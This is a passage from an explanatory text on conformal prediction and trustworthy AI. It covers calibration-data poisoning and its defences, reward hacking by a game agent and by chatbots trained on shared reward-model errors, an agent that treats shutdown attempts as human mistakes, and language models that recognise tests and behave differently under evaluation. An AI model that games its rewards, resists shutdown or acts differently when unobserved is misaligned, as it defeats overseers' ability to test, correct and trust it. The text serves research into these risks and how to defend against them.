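A hospital can allow for either one by choosing a higher rank. For random contamination of 5%, a correction from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* lowers the permitted error rate from 10% to 9.5%, so the threshold becomes the 905th smallest score. Against an attacker who picks the 50 records, the hospital needs the 950th smallest score. If nobody attacks, that threshold gives 95% coverage and larger sets than necessary.

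Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) refine this by working out which scores the altered records could originally have had. Their method searches for the highest threshold that the original labels could have produced if the attacker changed at most $k$ of them. In a test on photographs in ten classes, with a small calibration set and a 90% coverage target, changing two labels cut the coverage of ordinary sets from 89.7% to 85.9%. The method kept coverage at 90%, but its sets averaged 1.62 answers on clean data, compared with 1.41 for ordinary sets.

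### Making the sets useless

An attacker may prefer to make prediction sets too large to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the small change to an input that enlarges its prediction set the most. If every triage patient got the set {immediate, urgent, routine}, coverage would be 100%, but nurses would soon ignore the software.

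The same thing can happen through the calibration set. Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay, and someone changes 100 of the 999 calibration records to stays of 10,000 days. Only 899 genuine scores remain, so the 900th smallest score, which sets the interval width, is false, and every interval extends nearly 10,000 days on either side of the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the intervals can grow without limit only if the contaminated share is at least $\alpha$. A stricter coverage target is therefore easier to sabotage. At 99% coverage, ten false records out of 999 can make the intervals arbitrarily wide.

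### Splitting the data and voting

Scholten and Günnemann define a type of reliability for each aim. They limit the number of records that the attacker may add, delete or relabel, and count a change to a record's inputs as a deletion and an addition. A prediction set is coverage reliable if no attack within this limit can remove an answer from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one.

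Their defence against calibration poisoning splits the calibration set into parts, 22 in the main experiment. It assigns each image to a part using a number computed from that image alone, so adding or deleting one image affects only one part. Each part produces its own threshold and prediction set. The final set includes every answer that appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets. If each set independently has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer, the probability that at least 18 contain it is about 94%. Requiring 19 would lower that probability to about 83%, which is below 90%.

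This rule makes answers easier to remove than to add. An attacker has to tamper with five parts to remove an answer that appears in all 22 sets, but with 18 to add one that appears in none. The calculation treats the 22 sets as independent, which is not quite right because they are all for the same image, but measured coverage was still on target.

To protect against poisoned training data, Scholten and Günnemann split the data into 100 parts and train a separate classifier on each. The score for an answer depends on how many classifiers vote for it, and one poisoned image can change at most one vote because it is used to train only one classifier. The table shows their results on photographs in ten classes, with a target of 90%.

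| Data the attacker can poison | Coverage on clean data | Average set size | Coverage-reliable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | Over 93%, with 4 poisoned images |
| Training | 90.7% | 3.18 | Over 34%, with 4 poisoned images |
| Both | 92% | 3.41 | Over 31%, with 3 poisoned images in each |

Protecting the calibration set has little downside. An average prediction set size below one means some sets are empty. With up to 15 poisoned calibration images, over 87% of the prediction sets are still size reliable.

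Protecting the training data enlarges the prediction sets much more, because each classifier learns from only a hundredth of that data. The sets are more than three times as large, and about two thirds of them have no proven protection against four poisoned images removing an answer. The language model study involved a few hundred poisoned documents, far more than four, so it is unrealistic to expect this method to protect such models in its present form.

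Splitting also requires enough calibration cases. With 22 equal parts, the hospital needs at least 198 cases for 90% coverage and 2,178 for 99%.

Several hospitals may also want to calibrate together without pooling their records. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where some contributors are malicious and may send anything. Its method keeps coverage close to the target and can estimate the number of malicious contributors when it is unknown.

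### Choosing the limit and enforcing it

All the guarantees in this section depend on a number that must come from outside the data, such as the distance $r$ or the count of poisoned records. No method can help a hospital if an attacker rewrites its whole calibration set. The right number depends on who can access the records, and the hospital can only guess it unless ordinary security controls limit what each account can change. For example, if the hospital's database stops any account from changing more than 50 calibration records without a second person's approval, a threshold at the 950th score protects against one stolen password.

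Controls on changes do not detect records that were false when first entered, so the hospital still needs the specialists' spot checks described earlier. It can also log the source of each batch of training data and, if a batch turns out to be bad, remove it and retrain the model.

An attacker who gets into the hospital's server can shrink every patient's prediction set without poisoning any data, by changing the stored threshold from 0.75 to 0.40. This takes a few seconds. To guard against it, the hospital can digitally sign the classifier and threshold files after calibration, with a key that it keeps on another machine. The software then refuses to start if either file no longer matches its signature.

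Some attacks leave the prediction sets unchanged. If a thief copies the classifier, the hospital's coverage stays at 90%, but the thief can sell the copy or use it to search for adversarial examples in private. Encryption and strict access controls make theft harder. Outsiders can also imitate the classifier by sending it many inputs and training a model on its answers, so operators of public systems limit how many requests each user can make and watch for unusual patterns.

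Ransomware that locks the patient database leaves the hospital with no prediction sets. The defences are offline backups that staff have practised restoring and a triage procedure that nurses can follow on paper.

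## Objectives that differ from what people want

A system can do the wrong thing without any attacker if the objective its developers give it differs from what they want. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

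### Every guarantee depends on the chosen loss

Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss that the developer chooses, and its mathematics gives no reason to choose one loss over another. Suppose the boat's developers define the loss as the shortfall from a typical human score, and allow an average shortfall of 10%. The circling boat outscores people, so it passes, and the proof is sound. If they instead count a loss of 1 for every race that the boat doesn't finish, its loss is 1 in every race, so it fails.

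*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes the same point about learning theory in general. A standard bound shows that performance on sampled examples carries over to new ones, but only for the same loss and the same distribution. If the loss barely penalises an important error, even unlimited data and perfect training will not fix that.

One example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Its loss in each scene could be the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path the human took. If one scene in 10,000 contains an obstacle, and the model gives a probability of only 50% to the path around it, the loss in that scene is about 0.69, but this adds just 0.00007 to the average loss. Slightly better predictions of where drivers position themselves in a wide lane easily offset this, so a developer who compares average losses may choose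 the car that is more likely to hit the obstacle.

### Limiting a language model's worst answers

A developer can get closer to what people care about by asking them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit how harmful people find a chatbot's worst answers. People can't rate every answer before a user sees it, so the method relies on an automatic scorer, such as a toxicity detector, and uses human ratings to set its cut-off:

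1. Take a sample of prompts and let the model write several answers to each. People rate how harmful each answer is, and the automatic scorer scores it too.
2. For a given cut-off, keep only the answers whose automatic score is below it. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among the kept answers, or 0 if there are none.
3. Average these ratings over the worst tenth of the prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
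4. Choose the highest cut-off at which this total is within the limit, provided that it is also within the limit at every lower cut-off.

With 1,000 prompts, a limit of 0.30 and a margin of 0.03, the average rating of the 100 worst prompts must be at most 0.27. When a user later sends a prompt, the model writes answers until one scores below the cut-off.

Statisticians call the average over the worst share $1-\beta$ of cases the conditional value at risk. If $F^{-1}(p)$ is the rating at percentile $p$, it is

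$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

An average over all prompts can hide rare harm. If 10 of 1,000 prompts receive a harm rating of 1, the worst possible, and the rest receive 0, the overall average is only 0.01, but the average over the worst tenth of prompts is 0.1.

The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is poor, because the cut-off depends on human ratings. A poor scorer forces a stricter cut-off, so the model must write more answers before one passes. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 prompts and a version of the language model Llama 2. The measured risk stayed within the limits, and the model needed fewer attempts when the scorer agreed more closely with the ratings. However, a toxicity detector supplied the ratings instead of people, and versions of it retrained on skewed data served as the automatic scorer. The experiment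 therefore tests the statistics but not the quality of human judgement. The main theorem is also approximate because it describes what happens as the number of prompts grows, although two more cautious versions of the method have proofs for finite samples.

The method takes the raters' judgement as given. If they overlook a confident false claim about a medicine and rate it 0, the method counts the claim as harmless. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the sampled ones and that the model stays the same. If a developer later trains the model to get low scores from the toxicity detector, the model may learn insults that the detector misses, and the guarantee for the old cut-off no longer holds. The loss doesn't measure usefulness and counts a refusal as harmless, so a model that refuses every request meets any limit.

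### Mistakes that reward models share

Uncertainty estimates might also warn developers that an objective is wrong. Researchers have tested this idea on reward models, which many developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts people's choices:

$$P(\text{people prefer answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)}}.$$

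If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the higher-scoring answer should win 73% of comparisons between them. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers. If the reward model overrates some feature, the chatbot learns to produce more of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

Separately trained reward models may make different mistakes, so disagreement between them could warn of errors, and averaging their scores could cancel some of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with models that are small by current standards. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data but differed much more on other answers. When two reward models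 with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helped. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model scored the selected summaries higher than the original model's in 85.3% of cases when they were selected with a single reward model, and in 90% when they were selected with five separately pretrained ones.

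Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, did not correct mistakes that all five shared. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Chatbots trained to write good summaries made them twice as long and copied more of the original text. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

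In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near their training data, but far from that data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Adding more reward models, or measuring their disagreement better, would not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error shared by every judge on a panel (a judge is any model that grades another model's answers) cannot be identified from the panel's scores.

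Suppose four judges all score answer A at 8 and answer B at 6. The judges may be right, or A may deserve a 5 and all four overrate it by three points because it flatters the reader. The scores are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result. A bank has the same problem if it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Partly shared errors limit what averaging can do. If each of $J$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

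$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the average of four judges has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The average of a hundred judges has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5. Averaging the hundred judges therefore reduces the variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones would.

Disagreement among the judges can fall while the panel's average score becomes less accurate. If no judge is consistently stricter than another, the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their average, is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$. For four judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.375. If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.075, but the variance of the average error rises from 0.625 to 0.925. A developer who takes agreement as a sign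 of reliability would therefore prefer the less accurate panel.

### How search exploits the remaining error

A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for error in the judges' favour. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance $v$, the chance that a given answer's error exceeds $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-t^2/2v}$. Among $K$ answers, the largest error is therefore likely to be near the value that only one answer in $K$ exceeds. Setting $e^{-t^2/2v} = 1/K$ gives

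$$t = \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the winning answer's score exceeds its quality by at most this amount on average. The proof assumes only that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. The table gives this limit for the panels above, in units of one judge's standard deviation.

| Judges | Error variance of the average | Limit with 32 answers | Limit with 1,000 answers | Limit with 1,000,000 answers |
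|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The limit keeps growing slowly as the number of answers increases. A hundred judges and a million answers have the same limit as one judge and a thousand answers.

These are upper limits, and the real overstatement can be much smaller. In 120 simulated settings, it never exceeded 56% of the limit. But training a chatbot against its judges is a longer search than picking one answer from a list, and each new version learns from earlier scores. The proof covers a search that uses earlier scores only if the judges' errors still meet the same conditions. They may not, because training can push a chatbot towards the answers that the judges overrate.

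Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of up to five judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the answer that five judges scored highest on average was correct for only 10%. Five judges did about three percentage points better than one, and no more sophisticated way of combining their scores clearly beat the plain average.

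Developers can detect an error that the judges share only by using evidence from outside the panel, such as an answer key or a careful check by people. That evidence has its own errors, which look exactly like errors the judges share. If the outside grader's noise has a variance of 0.3, a panel with an error variance of 0.625 appears to have one of 0.925. A second outside grader solves this if the two graders' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. The developer measures the panel's errors against each grader, multiplies the two measurements for each item, and averages the products, so noise that appears in only one grader's marks averages out.

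It is hard to find two such graders when objectives are vague. Two outside reward models from different families ranked mathematics answers somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. Even for mathematics, a statistical certificate based on 80 pairs of answers was too loose to be useful, and a useful one would have needed around 100,000 pairs.

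### Giving less weight to doubtful rewards

An agent could give doubtful reward estimates less weight during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this by discounting an apparent reward more when there is more disagreement within an ensemble or between the people who rate the agent's actions.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that appeared to be worth 4 points each but were harmful. A standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and a cautious one 274 times, 93.6% fewer.

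The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where uncertainty is higher, and the experiment had this assumption built in. The raters were simulated, and the least consistent of them had five times as much random variation at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement among the raters indicated where the traps were. This does not explain the whole effect, because in a separate test, ensemble disagreement alone cut trap visits from about 16 per episode to 4.

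Neither disagreement among raters nor disagreement within an ensemble would have helped much with CoastRunners. The game counts points exactly, so raters who read the score would agree. An ensemble might disagree about the lagoon at first, but after the boat had circled thousands of times, every member would correctly predict a high score. More experience reduces uncertainty about a reward even when the reward is the wrong one. The list-writing assistant is similar, since all its reward models favoured lists.

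### An agent that is unsure of its objective

Uncertainty about the objective can also give an agent a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses this with a robot that can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action and letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person always decides correctly, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does best by deferring and has no reason to disable its off switch.

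One objection is that people make mistakes. Singha notes that models of this kind require strong assumptions about human rationality. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 40%. In general, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it learns. Once it is 95% sure that the action is good, it does better to ignore anyone who is wrong more than 5% of the time.

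The more serious objection is that the robot's confidence may be unjustified. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey constructs cases in which an error in the robot's model of possible objectives removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, developers might let a boat-racing agent consider many ways of weighing points against fuel but leave out finishing the race. The agent's uncertainty then covers only wrong objectives, so it learns which of them best fits people's behaviour and may become confident in it. When someone tries to stop the circling boat, the agent treats the attempt as a human mistake.

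### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest replacing the single objective with many specific requirements and testing the system on requirements not used in training. They call the framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from samples.

Each requirement consists of a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold for the average loss. A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in hazardous scenes. The second averages the loss over hazardous scenes only, so failures in them show up even though such scenes are rare on real roads. Good imitation can't compensate for these failures either, because there is no added benefit from lowering the average imitation loss further once it is below its threshold.

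A developer trains the system on some requirements and wants to know whether it also meets others from the same population. For each tested requirement, the developer squares the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or records 0 if the requirement is met. The misalignment gap is the average of these values over the whole population minus the average over the training requirements.

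The simplest way to estimate it is to test $N$ fresh requirements and $N$ random picks from the training requirements, with $k$ new examples for each. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-\delta$ for

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right\rceil.$$

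For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, $\ln(4/0.05)$ is about 4.382, so $N$ is 8 × 4.382 / 0.01, rounded up to 3,506. With ten examples for each requirement, the 3,506 training requirements and 3,506 fresh ones need 70,120 examples in total.

An error of 0.1 is larger than it looks because the excesses are squared. A car that missed every fresh requirement by 0.3 would have an average of 0.09. If it met all its training requirements, its gap would also be 0.09, and the test might not distinguish it from a car that met every requirement. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a second method that needs far fewer examples at high precision, but they prove that the number of fresh requirements must still grow with $1/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case.

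If the developer only wants a pass or a fail, 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples each are enough for a useful test. The system passes if its average loss on the examples is within the threshold for all 60 requirements. Suppose its true average loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements. Each such requirement has at least a 50% chance of failing the test, so each of the 60 draws has at least a 5% chance of producing a failure. The chance that the system passes all 60 is then at most $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. However, a good system can fail too, since a requirement that it only just meets will often appear violated by chance.

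The paper also describes a method that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models violated. The system then uses one of these models at random for each task. The proof assumes that a single model can meet every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training succeeds. With 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1, the method needs about 24,000 rounds for 95% confidence. The proof covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it can be expected to meet new ones.

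The population of requirements matters even more. The requirements take the place of patients in conformal prediction, so the guarantee covers only requirements like those in the population. If nobody includes a requirement about cyclists, the car can pass every test and still endanger them. Adding thousands of near-copies of one requirement would not help. The paper proposes that an AI agent could generate the requirements, but acknowledges that the agent might have the same blind spots as the system it tests, just as reward models share mistakes. A developer who changes the system after a failed test also needs new requirements for the next test.

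### Good behaviour in tests and in use

All these tests rely on a system behaving the same way in use as it does during testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what follows if a system's behaviour can depend on clues that it is being tested.

Suppose one agent always follows the rules, and another follows them in every situation that the test covers but not elsewhere. Both produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those results can show which agent the developer has. This holds only if both agents are possible. Whether an agent like the second arises in practice depends on the clues available and on how the agent was trained.

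One of the paper's examples is an agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent encounters in use. An agent passes every test if it takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. A statistician could conclude with 95% confidence that this agent fails in fewer than 0.3% of layouts like those in the test, but in use it would take the shortcut about half the time.

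An agent can do this without intending to deceive. It might have learned to navigate by the guardrails and get lost without them. Santos-Grueiro points out that behaviour in the test cannot distinguish such an agent from a deceptive one. The paper also reports that ordinary fine-tuning was enough to make a small Llama model comply when a prompt clearly indicated an evaluation and behave differently when it did not.

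The difference between test and use is limited if the clues are weak. Let $R$ be whether the agent is in a test or in use, with equal probability, and let $Z$ be everything that the agent can observe. The total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings is then at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the observations reveal about the setting. If the only clue points to the right setting 55% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.005, and no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. A 1% failure rate in tests could be up to 11% in use. With a clue that is right 75% of the time, the limit is 51 points, and with one that is right 96% of the time, the formula gives no limit at all.

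Tests find real failures, and broader tests leave fewer situations unexamined. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that tests are useless. Evidence from inside a model might distinguish agents that behave alike in tests, but researchers have not yet established which internal features indicate good behaviour in all situations.

Even a rigorous certificate can have a very narrow scope. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the error rates of judges, models that decide whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Their method takes a judge's error rate on its training examples and adds a penalty based on the compressed size of its fine-tuning in bits, so it doesn't need held-out cases. A judge whose fine-tuning compresses to very few bits can't have memorised thousands of examples, so its success on them is unlikely to be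 luck. The method can compress one judge's fine-tuning to around 80 bits. On a benchmark with about 300,000 examples, the certified upper bounds on the judges' error rates were between 17% and 23%, with 95% confidence.

Each certificate applies to answers from one fixed generator. It does not cover distribution shift, which for Lamb and colleagues includes changes to the generator's weights, its settings for choosing words, its system prompt (its standing instructions) or the mix of user prompts. Training a chatbot on the certified judge's verdicts changes the chatbot's weights, so the judge's certificate no longer applies.

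### When models recognise tests

While working on a task, recent language models often write that they may be in a test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest model did this more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, also found more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model considered the possibility of an alignment test in nearly every case.

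The guarantee may fail if a model suspects a test more often in tests than in real conversations and this suspicion changes its behavior, because swapping a test case with a real one would then change the probabilities. Suspicion that is equally common in both settings, or that doesn't affect behavior, does not by itself break exchangeability.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 10% of real conversations. Suppose also that it acts harmfully in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. Tests would then show a harm rate of 0.3%, but the rate in use would be 4.5%. A larger test of the same kind would only estimate the 0.3% more precisely. To detect this, developers need to know how often the model suspects a test in real conversations and whether it behaves differently when it does. A model might also recognise a test without its output showing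 this, which would make both measurements unreliable.

A developer can avoid the difference by calibrating on real conversations, chosen at random and rated afterwards. Future conversations are then exchangeable with the calibration cases as long as neither the model nor its users change. But this is possible only after release, and it doesn't help with disasters too rare to appear in a sample. If one conversation in a million leads to a disaster, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none.

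## How practitioners manage what the guarantee leaves out

Someone at the hospital has to decide what the triage classifier is for, find out who is missing from its records, approve its release and switch it off if it harms patients. Documents and tests from each stage can provide evidence about risks that coverage does not measure. In *Trustworthy AI*, Li and colleagues describe this as a continuous process, in which people use what they learn from a system in use to revise its data and design.

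### Defining the task and documenting the data

The first document states what the system is for. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to describe who will use a device and in what setting, how much of the work it automates, and how staff will use its output.

For the triage classifier, the statement might be that nurses in an adult emergency department see a prediction set after taking vital signs and then assign the urgency level themselves. Children are outside this intended use, so the calibration set doesn't need to include any, but the software should reject their cases. The statement also helps the hospital work out whom to consult, including patients, who never see the software but have the most to lose if they wait too long.

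The next step is to record where the data came from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets" in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet contains answers to a standard list of questions about why the dataset was created, whom it includes, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses would be unsuitable. A provenance record is more detailed and lists the source of each batch of data and every later change.

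Under the FDA draft, manufacturers would also report much of the same information, including the sites, the dates and the known limitations of the data. If clinicians supplied the labels, the manufacturer should report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their answers varied. For triage, the manufacturer may have to report that one nurse chose each level within a few minutes and nobody checked it. Even simple fields need definitions, because a manufacturer may use "sex" to mean sex at birth when the hospital's records contain what patients reported.

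Documentation can reveal gaps that no calculation on the data would find. If the datasheet notes that all 999 calibration patients arrived on weekdays, a reader knows that the guarantee does not cover weekends. Agarwal and colleagues also want analysts to record the reasonable choices they made, such as how they cleaned the data, so that others can test whether a different choice would change the result.

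Organisations often neglect this work. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for a 2021 study. Of these, 92% had experienced a "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused trouble much later. In 2024, Xinyu Yang and colleagues analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, where a reader would look for biases and limitations, had the least content.

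### Checking the data and the model

Before training, developers check the data for duplicates, leakage and features that happen to correlate with the answer. The FDA gives the example of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas, so a model can learn to recognise the ruler instead of the disease. If the test photographs also contain rulers, the model still looks accurate, and a conformal predictor calibrated on such photographs would still reach its target coverage. The mistake shows up only in photographs from a clinic that uses rulers differently.

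Under the draft guidance, developers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from the training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match what the device will meet in use. This rules out deleting the hardest patients from the test data, the mistake made earlier with the 50 hardest calibration patients.

For the final test, the FDA generally wants data that is kept from the developers and comes from sites that played no part in development. It suggests that three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. For tools that support a clinician's decision, they may also need to compare clinicians working with and without the device.

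Published studies suggest that many systems have had weaker tests. Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2020, and 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that, of those using predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias.

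Developers who use conformal prediction still need these tests. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* points out that the guarantee also depends on correct software, so developers should measure coverage even when it is guaranteed in theory. For example, the calibration program might replace a missing blood pressure reading with a typical value, while the program on the ward replaces it with zero. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the classifier the hospital is using.

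Testing at other sites can also reveal differences in coverage that calibration on pooled data averages out. Suppose a manufacturer calibrates the classifier on equal numbers of patients from three hospitals, where coverage turns out to be 96%, 90% and 84%. The average is 90%, but a fourth hospital can't tell which of the three it resembles. It can get its own guarantee by calibrating on its own patients, but this changes the threshold, so the hospital would no longer be using the device as the manufacturer tested it.

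US manufacturers may be able to allow for such changes under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which lets them describe planned modifications in advance and have the agency authorise them together with the device. A plan for local recalibration would presumably specify how many patients each hospital needs, who checks their labels, and how far the threshold may move before the manufacturer has to investigate.

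### Release, monitoring and incidents

The people who decide on release should set their criteria before they see the test results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing number afterwards. The FDA asks for success and failure criteria in the study plan.

If the triage hospital wants 95% confidence that coverage is above 85% for ambulance patients, and it tests 200 of them, the prediction sets must contain the right triage level for at least 179. A classifier with true coverage of 90% would still fail this test about a third of the time, so the hospital should test more patients or accept that it may reject a good system. It can also limit the release, for example by running the classifier for a month without showing nurses the results.

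The FDA draft acknowledges that testing before release may not control every risk, because patients, diseases and equipment change. A monitoring plan should cover changes in the mix of patients, corrupted inputs such as missing values or duplicate records, and changes in how staff use the device. Staff may not notice a decline in the device's performance, particularly if the process is highly automated or a different clinician sees the patient's outcome.

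Drift tests on recorded outcomes can detect some of these changes. Bellotti and Zhao note that prediction set size is useful when outcomes take years to arrive, because a developer can measure it immediately. If the average set for ambulance patients grows from 1.5 to 2.2 levels in a month, the hospital should investigate, even though it doesn't yet know whether coverage has changed.

Whether anyone monitors a device in this way depends partly on how it reached the market. Many US devices are cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require a performance monitoring plan in these applications, but it may require one for a new type of device or as a condition of approving a high-risk device.

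Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but the hospital needs a more specific rule for choosing which cases to investigate itself. Staff cannot investigate all of the roughly five misses a day that 90% coverage allows. They could investigate every case where the set left out "immediate" for a patient who turned out to need it, whether or not the nurse corrected the mistake.

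To learn from these cases, the hospital needs to log the classifier version, the threshold, the inputs, the set the nurse saw and the level the nurse chose. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the set omitted the right level or the nurse overruled a correct set. The hospital must also decide in advance who can switch the classifier off overnight, and nurses need enough practice to work without it.

### Safeguards that interfere with one another

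A hospital that adopts every safeguard may find that some weaken others. Cresswell considers five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification. For each of the ten pairs, the literature contains examples of each aim harming the other. For example, giving more weight to a small group in training can make a model memorise that group's records, explanations can help an attacker work out who was in the training data, and explaining a doubtful prediction can make it look more certain than it is.

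Cresswell looked at only one or a few standard techniques for each aim, but found a harmful interaction every time and concluded that such interactions are pervasive. This is good evidence that they are easy to find, but weaker evidence of how much they matter, because Cresswell searched for harmful effects and didn't estimate their typical size. Cresswell also mentions helpful effects, such as some fairness methods protecting against ordinary membership inference, although these methods leave the model more exposed to attackers who take group membership into account.

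For the triage classifier, calibrating separately on the 200 ambulance patients works well without privacy, and private calibration with $\varepsilon = 1$ works well on all 999 patients. But if the hospital calibrates privately on the ambulance patients alone, the formula from *Private Prediction Sets* gives a rank of about 201 when there are only 200 scores, so these patients' prediction sets would contain nearly every triage level.

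Cresswell recommends six steps for practitioners:

1. Before development, list the aims that matter and rank them, with the help of developers, users and the people whom the system affects.
2. Choose a measure for each aim and automate the tests where possible, while recognising that some goals resist measurement.
3. Work out how the planned techniques could interact before using them.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harmful interaction is.
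5. After applying a technique for one aim, measure its effect on all the others as well as on accuracy.
6. Settle conflicts according to the ranking from step 1.

In the example, the hospital would find the conflict at the third step, before anyone wrote code. If it ranks useful prediction sets for ambulance patients above privacy, it can raise $\varepsilon$ to 2, which lowers the threshold to about the 192nd score but weakens the privacy guarantee. If it ranks privacy higher, it can wait until it has 400 ambulance patients, which would allow a threshold at about the 383rd score with $\varepsilon = 1$.

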